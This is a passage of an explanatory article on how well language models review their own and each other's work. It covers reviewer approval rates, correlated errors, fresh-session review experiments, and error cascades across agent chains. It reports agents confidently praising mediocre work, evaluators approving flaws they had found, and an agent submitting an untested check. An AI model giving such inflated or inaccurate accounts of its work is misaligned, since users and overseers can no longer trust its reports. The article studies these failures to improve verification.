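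P(correct given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)k)

With p = 0.7 and a = 0.95, the result depends on the false-acceptance rate as follows.

| False-acceptance rate k | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | P(correct given accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 66.5 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 66.5 | 18 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 66.5 | 6 | 0.92 |

In the top row, the reviewer accepts right and wrong work equally often, and its approval adds nothing to the 70% that the user could have assumed before the review. The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

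odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × a/k

Each acceptance multiplies the odds by a/k, which is 1.19 when k is 0.8 and 4.75 when k is 0.2. Neither form has a term for repeatability.

The study of medical images gives a rough idea of real values. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers and, judging by the balanced accuracy of plain review, roughly 82% of their right ones. If an author is right 70% of the time, approval by such a reviewer would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to about 73%.

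### Why asking again adds little

Reviews by one model tend to fail on the same artifacts, so a user can't rely on asking several times to make up for a lenient reviewer. That would work if the verdicts were independent, because each acceptance would multiply the odds by a/k again.

Suppose the model can detect the error in half of the author's wrong functions but not in the other half. The reviewer accepts 25% of the functions with detectable errors and 95% of the rest, which it can't distinguish from correct functions. Its overall false-acceptance rate is then 0.6, as in the third row of the table above. The next table shows the probability that a function is correct after a run of acceptances, again with p = 0.7 and a = 0.95.

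| Acceptances in a row | If the verdicts were independent | With hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.82 |

Three reviews remove nearly all the visible errors. After that, the accepted functions include 70 correct ones for every 15 with hidden errors, and further reviews can't separate them because the model treats both the same way. A user who assumed the reviews were independent would be more than 99% sure that an accepted function was correct, when it has an 18% chance of being wrong.

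Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, proves a general version of this ceiling. The work is a theoretical preprint that has not gone through peer review, and it contains no controlled experiments. The bound uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty. Let T be whether the output is correct, G the output, A₁ to Aₖ the verdicts from k reviews (here k is a number of reviews), and Z a variable that describes where the author and reviewer fail together. Then

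I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

The symbol "| G" means that the output G is already known. The bound assumes that once G and Z are known, the verdicts add no information about correctness. The verdicts and Z together therefore contain exactly as much information about correctness as Z alone. The verdicts alone can't contain more than the two together, so they can't contain more than Z, however many reviews there are.

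In the invented example, Z is whether the function has a visible error. Before any review, the user's uncertainty about a function is 0.88 bits. One verdict removes 0.13 bits on average, and repeated verdicts can remove at most 0.31 in total. A second review therefore helps, but further reviews soon add little.

How much the bound proves about real models depends on the choice of Z. If Z is defined as whether the output is correct, the assumption holds automatically and the bound means only that verdicts can't contain more information than the truth. Brilliant acknowledges this and proposes fixing Z in advance, for instance with a published list of 17 types of error, but doesn't carry this out or show that the ceiling is low for any real system. The assumption also excludes a reviewer that works out the right answer from the task description despite the blind spots it shares with the model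 that wrote the output. A capable model will sometimes do that. The preprint helps work out what shared errors would imply but doesn't establish how common they are.

Brilliant states that reviewing with the same model in a fresh context does not meet the independence conditions, because the blind spots from training remain. Brilliant calls the practice an engineering heuristic and leaves testing its value to future experiments. The preprint gives several fresh-context reviews of one output as a natural case where the bound applies. A user who opens ten new sessions may get ten verdicts that don't influence one another, but all ten can still miss the same hidden error.

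### Errors shared between models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the models' mistakes matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

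Part of this agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did pairs with the same underlying architecture on the leaderboard that recorded it. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models had more errors in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. A reviewer from a different company, or one with a higher score, may therefore still share the original model's errors.

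These figures bear directly on the false-acceptance rate. If a reviewer judges an answer by comparing it with its own, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake:

k = P(reviewer also wrong given author wrong) × P(same wrong answer given both wrong)

For example, if the reviewer gets half of the author's failed questions wrong and the two agree on 60% of those, k is 0.3. If the reviewer is the same model in a new session, both rates should usually be higher, since a model often repeats its own errors on a second attempt, as the medical-image study found.

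Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company as a judge in this way, and each one overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was especially strong for some models from the judge's own company. This resembles self-preference but can occur without any preference for familiar text. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

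### When a review improves the result

In ordinary use, the reviewer sees the proposed answer and can reason about it, so it may do better than a comparison with its own answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. They measured verifier gain:

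verifier gain = P(correct given accepted) − p

This is the improvement a developer would get by having the author produce answers until the reviewer accepts one, with no limit on attempts. For the reviewer in the earlier table, the gain is 0.03 when k is 0.8 and 0.22 when k is 0.2. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by running the procedure with 144 combinations of author and reviewer. With up to ten attempts per problem, the actual improvements closely followed the predicted ones.

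The main comparison used 21 models from four families. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, somewhat larger when it verified answers from another model in its family, and largest when it verified answers from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were no better at improving their own results. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families.

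For the stronger reasoning models, self-verification gained almost nothing even though the reviewer worked in a fresh context, outside the author's session. According to the paper, the reviewer received only the problem and the author's answer, but the prompt also includes a question about whether the reasoning is sound, so the reviewer may have seen some of the written solution.

Two things other than favouritism could contribute to this result. The first is that reasoning models already check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Once a model has corrected the errors it can detect, a second check by the same model has little left to find.

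The other is how the gain is calculated. With a = 0.95 and k = 0.2, the gain is 0.22 for an author who is right 70% of the time but only 0.04 for one who is right 95% of the time. A strong model reviewing itself is reviewing an accurate author, while its average across families includes weaker authors. Some of the advantage of cross-family review would therefore appear even if the reviewer judged everyone's work equally well.

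The false-acceptance rates are better evidence of shared errors, because the formula for k doesn't contain the author's accuracy. Lu and colleagues used numerical representations of the solutions' content to measure how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Reviewers accepted more of the author's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. This held across 108 pairings of models from different families, where shared authorship can't explain it.

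Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for tasks that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as stating it. So a model that is wrong about how `weekday()` numbers the days is unlikely to catch the error by rereading the code.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

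The open models in that study are small by current standards. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two recent commercial systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Each system wrote solutions to 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty and reviewed both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run code, and returned a final program. Hidden tests then showed whether the draft and the final program were correct.

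A repair is a failing draft that passes after review, and a regression is a passing draft that fails after review.

| Author | Reviewer | Passing drafts | Repairs | Regressions | Passing after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Codex's review of its own drafts shows that a model can usefully review itself in a fresh context. It repaired 21 of its 33 failures and raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%, a statistically significant improvement. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex checks its work less than Claude does while writing, since it averaged 38.5 seconds per draft and Claude averaged 86.2. That would leave more errors for a second pass to find, and it fits Lu and colleagues' account of models that already check as they write.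 The experiment didn't test Codex reviewing its drafts in the session where it wrote them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fresh context and how much from a second look.

Claude's drafts got worse overall when a model from another company reviewed them. Only ten drafts were failing before review and 106 were passing, so the reviewer, Codex, had few drafts to repair and many it could break. It broke 13, in one case by replacing a working solution with a different design that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this by requiring Codex to write a complete program every time, without asking it to decide separately whether the draft needed changing.

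The experiment used only two models, so it can't separate the benefit of a different model family from the benefit of a stronger reviewer. Claude repaired more of Codex's failures than Codex did, but Claude was also the better programmer. A developer with access to both would have gained nothing from combining them on these problems. Claude alone solved 106, while having Codex write and Claude review solved 104 at about twice the cost per problem.

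### Checks that run the work

A test that runs the function on a Saturday avoids the model's blind spots. In Brilliant's framework, its result gives information about correctness that comes from neither the artifact's appearance nor the shared blind spot, so the limit on repeated reviews doesn't apply.

Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. Lean, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Brilliant cites a system in which fairly small language models proposed proofs and Lean checked them. The system solved 88.1% of a standard set of problems, more than systems using larger models without such a check. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

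Even simple checks can be useful. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, added fixed rules to an agent that answered questions by searching documents, including a rule that checked whether the proposed answer appeared in any retrieved text. The rules accounted for eight of the nine corrections, with no extra calls to a model. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, so it shows that such rules can work but not how often. Afoud and Wu also note that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". A fixed rule always gives the same result on the same artifact and passes any error it doesn't cover, so the agent's test on a Sunday would pass the faulty business-day function every time.

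If the same model writes the code and the check, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose an agent that thinks Saturday is day 6 looks for a Saturday to test by searching for a date on which `weekday()` returns 6. It will find a Sunday, and the test will pass. The pass is real, but the agent tested the wrong day because of the mistake the test should have caught.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checks written by agents. For each of 222 tasks, an agent wrote a program that had to accept any valid solution and reject invalid ones, and the researchers ran it on hidden examples of both. The checks from 19 models rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones. With p = 0.7, accepted work would be correct about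 97% of the time at these rates, far better than with the lenient reviewers above, but about a third of the correct work would be rejected. The 97% is probably too high for self-review, because the researchers constructed the invalid solutions, while an agent's own mistakes are more likely to match gaps in its check.

Most of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from checks that rejected every solution to a task. In a task about a credit-card application, Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its own trial solution left out the same query, so the trial could not expose the mistake, and the check rejected all nine valid solutions. The trial had not passed, because the agent had used up its allowance for running code, but the agent submitted the check anyway.

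People make similar mistakes when they write checks. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 tasks from an established benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passes. They recommend confirming that a check accepts a correct solution and other solutions the task permits. For the business-day function, a user could count the business days in one calendar week by hand, then confirm that the test accepts that total and rejects one that includes Saturday.

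## Review in a fresh context: the procedure and its tests

A test that includes a Saturday shows whether the business-day function counts Saturdays, but not whether it handles an end date earlier than the start date or whether its documentation would mislead another programmer. The user still needs a reviewer for questions that no test covers, and the easiest one to get is usually the same model in a new session.

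### The procedure

Fresh-context review takes five steps. For the business-day function, they are:

1. Produce the artifact. The agent writes the function in an ordinary session, which fills up with requests, files, reasoning and test output.
2. Export it. The user saves the function to a file and leaves the conversation behind.
3. Open a new session, and check that the software doesn't load notes from the old one.
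4. Ask for a review against stated criteria. The reviewer lists each problem with its location and, where possible, an input that exposes it.
5. Return the findings. The user confirms them and passes those that hold up to whichever session will make the repair.

An exported file can still contain the author's reasoning. If the agent wrote "Saturday is day 6" in a comment beside the weekend test, the new session will read it. Removing every comment would be a mistake, because comments are part of the work and the reviewer might catch the error in this one. But the user can safely leave out assurances such as "tested, weekends work", which give the reviewer a conclusion and no way to check it.

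Song's review prompt is a usable model for the criteria. The reviewer checks factual accuracy, internal consistency, whether the work would function in its intended setting, how a reader might misunderstand it, and what is missing. For each problem, the reviewer must give the location, a description, the type of error, its severity and a suggested fix. Khullar and colleagues wanted ratings instead of lists, so they described the points on their scale. For example, a patch that addressed the main issue but failed on edge cases deserved a 5 or 6. They also found that telling the reviewer to judge "objectively" or "fairly" changed the ratings very little.

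Returning the findings to the original session in the last step has a drawback, because the agent will weigh them with its old reasoning still in view. Specific findings help because they are hard to argue away. For example, anyone can check the finding "The function counts Saturday 10 October 2026 as a business day" by running the function on that date.

### What to include in the new session

The user also has to decide how much to tell the reviewer. The three usual choices lead to different conclusions about the line `weekday() >= 6`.

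| The reviewer receives | What it can work out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The function only | The line skips Sundays but not Saturdays | A false alarm if the firm works on Saturdays |
| The function and the original request | Whether counting Saturdays is what the user asked for | The user may have changed the requirements later in the conversation |
| The function, the request and evidence | Whether the recorded trials support the claim that weekends work | The author chose the trials, and tried only a Sunday |

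Evidence the reviewer gathers is safer than evidence the author selected. A reviewer with permission to run code can try the function on all seven days of a week, which takes seconds and covers Saturday even if the author didn't think of it.

*VeriHarness* (2026), on checking the work of agents over long tasks, gives four reasons why a model can usefully verify its own output. The reviewer has the same tools as the author but directs them at a particular claim. A reviewer that sees several attempts can investigate the points on which they disagree, and one with a finished artifact can concentrate on testing it. A checklist drawn from past failures can point to a requirement that every attempt missed. None of these advantages depends on removing a bias, so a fresh-context review that includes them may beat an unaided self-review even if the old conversation did no harm.

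### Chain-of-Verification

Hiding a draft from the model that checks it predates today's coding agents. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used this practice to reduce invented facts. A model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York. It then writes questions to check the draft, answers them without seeing the draft, and uses the answers to write a final version. One question asks where Hillary Clinton was born. The answer is Chicago, so the final list should leave her out.

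The researchers varied what the model had in view while it answered the check questions. In the joint version, the draft stayed in the context. In the two-step version, the model answered all the questions together in a new prompt that didn't contain the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate new prompt, so the answers couldn't influence one another either. For biographies, they also tried the factored version with an added cross-check, where the model compared each answer with the draft and marked contradictions.

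All the results below come from Llama 65B, a Meta model that had no training as an assistant and worked from a few examples in the prompt. The first two columns give precision on lists, the third gives F1 on short factual answers, and the last gives the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic fact-checker could support.

| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Short answers | Biographies |
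|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with cross-check | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, which is direct evidence that a draft in the context can make the check worse, but the size of the benefit varied. On short answers, most of the improvement over the draft came from asking check questions at all, and hiding the draft added only 0.02. On biographies, the largest single gain came from the cross-check, when the model could see the draft again. What worked there was answering without the draft and then comparing the answers with the draft. The two list tasks had only 56 and 55 questions, so small differences between the versions that hide the draft, such as 0.36 against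 0.32, mean little.

Precision can also rise because a model deletes more. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per answer by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The trade-off was better for biographies. The share of supported facts and the average length imply that wrong facts roughly halved, from about 7 to 3.5, while right ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

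Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared ways of wording the check questions, using the Wikipedia lists. Hiding the draft raised precision from 0.15 to 0.22 with open questions, but only to 0.19 with yes/no questions. A question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim in the new context, and the researchers give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with such claims whether they were right or wrong. For the business-day function, it would be better to ask "What does Python's `weekday()` return for a Saturday?" than "Does this function skip weekends correctly?"

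The model can answer the first of those questions without seeing the function. If it answers 5, comparing that with `>= 6` exposes the error. But if it learned the wrong numbering in training, it answers 6 and the check misses the bug. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where a model without outside data may validate its own wrong answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's knowledge limits the method and suggest adding a search tool.

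Researchers still use the factored version as a baseline. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts it to mathematics, with two to four check questions for each solution, because this version keeps the model from repeating its original reasoning.

### Cross-Context Review

Chain-of-Verification checks one fact at a time, but many faults in a program or document aren't errors in a single fact. Song's Cross-Context Review, published in March 2026 and later revised, gives the whole artifact to a new session. It is the most direct published test of the advice to review in a fresh context.

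Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts (programs, technical documents and presentation scripts) in Korean on software topics. Song then had 150 errors planted in them, an average of five each. Besides the Saturday error, a login guide used the same key to sign two kinds of security token, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol Anthropic had created. The same model reviewed the artifacts under four conditions.

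| Review | Context | Language of the review | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | English | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The conversation that produced the artifact | Korean | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The artifact and the original request | English | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The original conversation and the first review | Korean | 21.7% |

Suppose an artifact contains five planted errors and the reviewer reports nine problems, two of which match. Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (9 + 5), or 28.6%. One more false alarm would lower it to 26.7%, which is below the score for a single self-review, so the top two conditions are very close.

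The second self-review was meant to rule out the possibility that any advantage of the fresh session came simply from reviewing twice. Reviewing again in the original session didn't help, as precision was 21.0%, compared with 26.2% for the first review. Song suggests that the model added weak findings instead of reconsidering its earlier judgment, though nobody analysed the added findings. The fresh session beat the second self-review in the first run of the experiment (p < 0.001) and in the average of three runs (p = 0.004, after correction for multiple comparisons).

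Song concludes that if a user wants a second review, it is better to run it in a fresh session. That is reasonable, but the scores don't show how many errors the second review finds that the first self-review missed, which is what makes it useful. F1 measures each review separately, so a fresh session could score well by finding the same errors again.

### What the revision withdrew

The first version of Song's paper claimed that the fresh session also beat the single self-review and the fresh session with the request. Those advantages came from the first run. A model samples its words partly at random, so the same reviewer will report different problems in the same artifact from run to run, and one run can favour a condition by luck.

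While auditing the data for the revision, Song also excluded one run of the single self-review because its records could not be verified, leaving only two runs for the condition most relevant to the usual advice. Across the remaining runs, the lead over a single self-review has a p-value of 0.26, meaning that if the two conditions were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The lead over the fresh session with the request has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

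With these results, the paper no longer supports the claim most readers would take from it, that a review in a new session finds more errors than one in the old session. A new session may still have a modest advantage, because an experiment with 30 artifacts can easily miss one.

Language also complicates the comparison. The original sessions, including their reviews, were in Korean, while the new sessions defaulted to English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions, but the scoring software partly matched keywords against a Korean answer key, which would put the fresh sessions at a disadvantage. Song is uncertain which effect was larger. Both fresh conditions were in English, so language can't explain the difference between them, but it could explain part of the gap between the fresh session and the second self-review, which is the only clear result left.

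Song's use of planted errors may have made self-review look better than it is. In ordinary work, the conversation contains the reasoning that led the author to the mistake, such as the remark that Saturday is day 6. A planted error is unlikely to have such reasoning behind it. Khullar and colleagues found that models reviewing code were lenient mostly toward what they had actually produced, so planting errors afterwards could hide much of that leniency.

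The low score for the fresh session with the request is harder to interpret. Song tentatively suggests that any material from the original session anchors the reviewer, even a plain statement of what the user wanted. The request may also have been of little use in this experiment. A reviewer can find a wrong weekend test or a misattributed protocol without knowing what the user asked for, and comparing the artifact with the request would not have earned points. In real work, some of the worst errors are departures from the request, and a reviewer that hasn't seen it can't find them. A user who worries about anchoring could ask for a list of problems from the artifact alone and then supply the request in the same session.

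### Comparison with the controlled change of format

Khullar and colleagues found a clear benefit from a new context, but Song's revised results do not show one. Both findings are plausible because the experiments differ. Khullar and colleagues changed little apart from the patch's place in the conversation, so language and chance variation in the artifact can't account for the difference they found. Their reviewer also rated a patch, while Song's had to search a document for an unknown number of errors. A model can rate a patch too generously and still notice its problems when asked to list them.

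The evidence for a fresh context is therefore good when a user is deciding whether to accept a piece of work, but weak when the user wants a list of its faults.

The experiment with ratings also has a gap. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study agents that work through many turns, or what happens when software condenses a long transcript to save space. Developers are most tempted to ask for a review in place during long sessions, partly because it costs less. The service can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation, but it must process a separate reviewer's context from scratch.

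### An untested hypothesis about fresh reviewers

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat the benefit of a fresh reviewer as an open question. Their paper is a mathematical model of when several agents do better than one, and review enters it through a short formula:

failure after review = e(1 − q′) + e × q′ × r, where q′ = q(1 − s)

Here e is the author's failure rate, and q is the share of those failures the reviewer would catch if its own failures were unrelated to the author's. The variable s is the probability that the two share the cause of a failure, and r is the probability that a second attempt fails after the reviewer catches the first. The reviewer's effective recall, q′, falls as s rises.

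In an invented example, suppose 20% of outputs fail (e = 0.2), a reviewer catches 60% of the failures whose cause it doesn't share (q = 0.6), and 20% of the failures it catches remain after revision (r = 0.2). If a self-check in the original session shares the cause of half the failures, its effective recall is 0.3 and the failure rate drops from 20% to 15.2%. If a fresh reviewer shares the cause of only a fifth of them, its effective recall is 0.48 and the failure rate drops to 12.3%.

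The advantage in this example comes entirely from the assumption that s is smaller in a fresh context. Anchan and Sen call this assumption "plausible and not established". In its favour, they cite work by Huang and colleagues on models that tend to repeat an error when they reconsider an answer in the same context. They also note that a fresh context supplies no new information and can only change how well the model uses what it has. If most failures come from confusions learned in training, s will be high in both contexts and a fresh context will help little.

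The formula also overestimates how much reviewers help, because it leaves out cases where they break correct work, as Codex did with some of Claude's programs.

Anchan and Sen propose giving the same review prompt for the same set of outputs both inside the session that produced them and in a fresh context. If the hypothesis is right, failures will fall further with the fresh reviewer, and its advantage will grow with the length of the original context. Their own experiments included no reviewer, and they list reviewer recall among the quantities still to be measured.

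Existing work meets part of this test.

| Requirement | Khullar and colleagues | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Same work reviewed in both places | Yes | Yes |
| Same review prompt | Nearly (same rating scale, small changes of wording) | No, the language of the review differed |
| A full working session as the original context | No, one or two turns | Yes |
| Original contexts of different lengths | No | No |
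| Failure rate measured after a second attempt | No | No |

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. An experimenter could stop coding agents after short, medium and long sessions, ask for a verdict in both the original session and a fresh one, allow one repair, and run hidden tests on the result. If the fresh reviewer's advantage grew with session length, the content of the long session might be biasing the original reviewer, or its length alone might be lowering accuracy. Padding the fresh session with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

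### Whether a fresh reviewer is thorough

Even the best condition in Song's experiment scored below 30%, which suggests that a reviewer in a new session, with no stake in the work and no misleading history, can still read carelessly.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured this by having two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Neither model had written the papers, so every review took place in a fresh context. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and confirmed that a reviewer could detect each one from evidence left in the text or figures. For instance, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results section reported 2.25.

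The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the tables. Detection varied widely by type of error. Without the instruction to cross-check, Pixtral found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

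Other results suggest that the models often wrote plausible reviews without properly reading the papers. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including the group that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. When they received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. Pixtral found only 14% to 18% of the planted errors in an ordinary review, even though it had proposed those errors itself in a separate context.

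Both models are well behind the best current models, so the percentages probably understate what a recent model would find. The audit has no same-context condition, so it can't show whether a fresh context helped. Alharbi tested the instruction to verify only on manuscripts with planted errors. The instruction nearly doubled the detection rate, but it may also have produced more complaints about sound passages, a risk Anthropic warns about in its guide to Claude Code.

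Song's paper contains a smaller example from its own history. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, two of them critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables. Another fresh session then checked the references and found ten more problems. Seven of the 15 reference entries had wrong or invented author names, and three works cited in the text had no entry. The earlier session had checked the numbers and the argument but not whether the cited authors existed. Both sessions had a fresh context but different tasks, so a user who wants the references or anything else specific checked should say so.

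### What developers report

Developers who build agents for long tasks often separate the author from the reviewer. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs (InfoQ, 2026), describes one such system in a post for Anthropic. He had found that agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show whether a design is good.

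His system for building web applications had three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the running application by clicking through it in a browser. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. For one stage, building a level editor for a video game, they agreed on 27 criteria. If the application fell below a fixed quality threshold, the stage failed and the generator received the evaluator's findings.

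Rajasekaran calls the separation a strong lever but says it didn't remove the leniency by itself. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned their way to approving the work anyway. They also tested superficially and missed faults in less obvious places. He needed several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. On this account, the main benefit of separation is that a developer can tune the evaluator without changing the generator.

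In the post's comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a video-game editor from a one-sentence request, once as a single agent and once with all three agents. The single agent's game ignored the player's input. The three-agent version was playable, though a wall blocked the player's way, and it cost more than 20 times as much. It had a separate evaluator, a 16-feature specification, design guidance, agreed criteria and a browser for testing, and any of these might account for the improvement. In his work on page design, Rajasekaran noticed that giving the generator the grading criteria improved its first attempt, before the evaluator had reviewed anything.

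*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different response to the same weakness. The model's developers observed that even advanced reasoning models can produce good work but often struggle to judge whether it is correct without an answer key. They therefore trained the model to verify its own attempts, especially in difficult cases, and report that this sped up training and improved the attempts. This training targets a weakness in the model that a new session would not fix. The report does not compare reviewing in the original context with reviewing in a new one.

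These accounts are useful evidence of what developers found worth building and of failures that might never appear in a controlled experiment. They can't show how much of the benefit comes from the fresh context, because nobody also tested the same evaluator, with the same instructions and tools, after it had read the generator's full conversation.

After Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the earlier model, Rajasekaran came closer to isolating the evaluator's value by removing parts of the system one at a time. He dropped the division into stages and kept a single evaluation at the end. He found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could already do reliably, but that it still caught real faults in work at the edge of the model's ability.

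## How one agent's conclusion shapes the next agent's

Rajasekaran's system passes work between three agents, and other developers build longer chains. At each handoff, the next agent starts with a new context containing only what the previous agent or the software between them supplies. Each agent therefore has the fresh context that the usual advice recommends, but the text it receives often includes the previous agent's conclusion, which can be wrong.

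### A false figure in a chain of four

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a chain of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. In the paper's example, the researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion.

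| Handoff | What passes on | What drops out | Why the claim looks better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | The figure of $71.2 billion | The filing, with the true figure | It is an exact number from the agent that read the filing |
| Analyst to writer | The figure and a calculated rise of 8.3% | The warning that both numbers depend on one extraction | Two numbers now agree |
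| Writer to reviewer | A paragraph about rising costs and supply-chain disruptions | The line between reported facts and the writer's explanation | The rise now has a cause |
| Reviewer to reader | The paragraph, approved as sound reasoning | The fact that the reviewer had no filing | The claim has passed a review |

None of these steps adds evidence. The two numbers agree because the analyst calculated one from the other. By the example's figures, costs in the previous year were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have meant a fall of about 4%. The analyst calculated correctly from the false figure and got a rise, which the writer then explained. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Even a reviewer with none of the author's blind spots could approve this report, because nothing in the text contradicts the false figure.

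To measure how detectable such claims are, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, across 140 questions about real filings. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then audited each agent's text without the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that had the correct values flagged 91.9% in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the reviewer's.

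Some of this decline may come from figures that the later agents left out, since an auditor can't flag a number that is no longer there. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures reached the final text. If the GPT-4o-mini chain dropped a similar share, the program found nearly all the false figures that remained. But leaving out a figure doesn't always remove the error, since the writer might omit the $71.2 billion and keep the 8.3%.

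At the end of the chain, a program with the correct values could still find the false figures fairly easily, while GPT-4o, without those values, found only half. A stronger model would narrow that gap. When four models audited the researcher's raw figures, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5 397B. But skill helps mainly with figures that look odd. The four models flagged between 71% and 98% of the altered percentages, many of which were implausible, and between 49% and 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost of $71.2 billion is plausible for Boeing, so a model needs the filing to tell that it is wrong.

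### A wrong message beside the right evidence

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the next agent the source material, like the filing here, solves the problem. They used a single handoff and 750 questions from five benchmarks, four about written passages and one that asks for a database query. GPT-4o-mini drafted an answer with its reasoning. Five models (GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus) then answered the same question, with that message either shown or hidden. In the main comparison, these models also had the evidence they needed, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database.

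In 2,667 cases, the receiver could answer correctly from the evidence alone. When it also saw the message, it got 297 of these wrong (11.1%). The highest rate was for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where 24 of 75 correct answers became wrong (32%).

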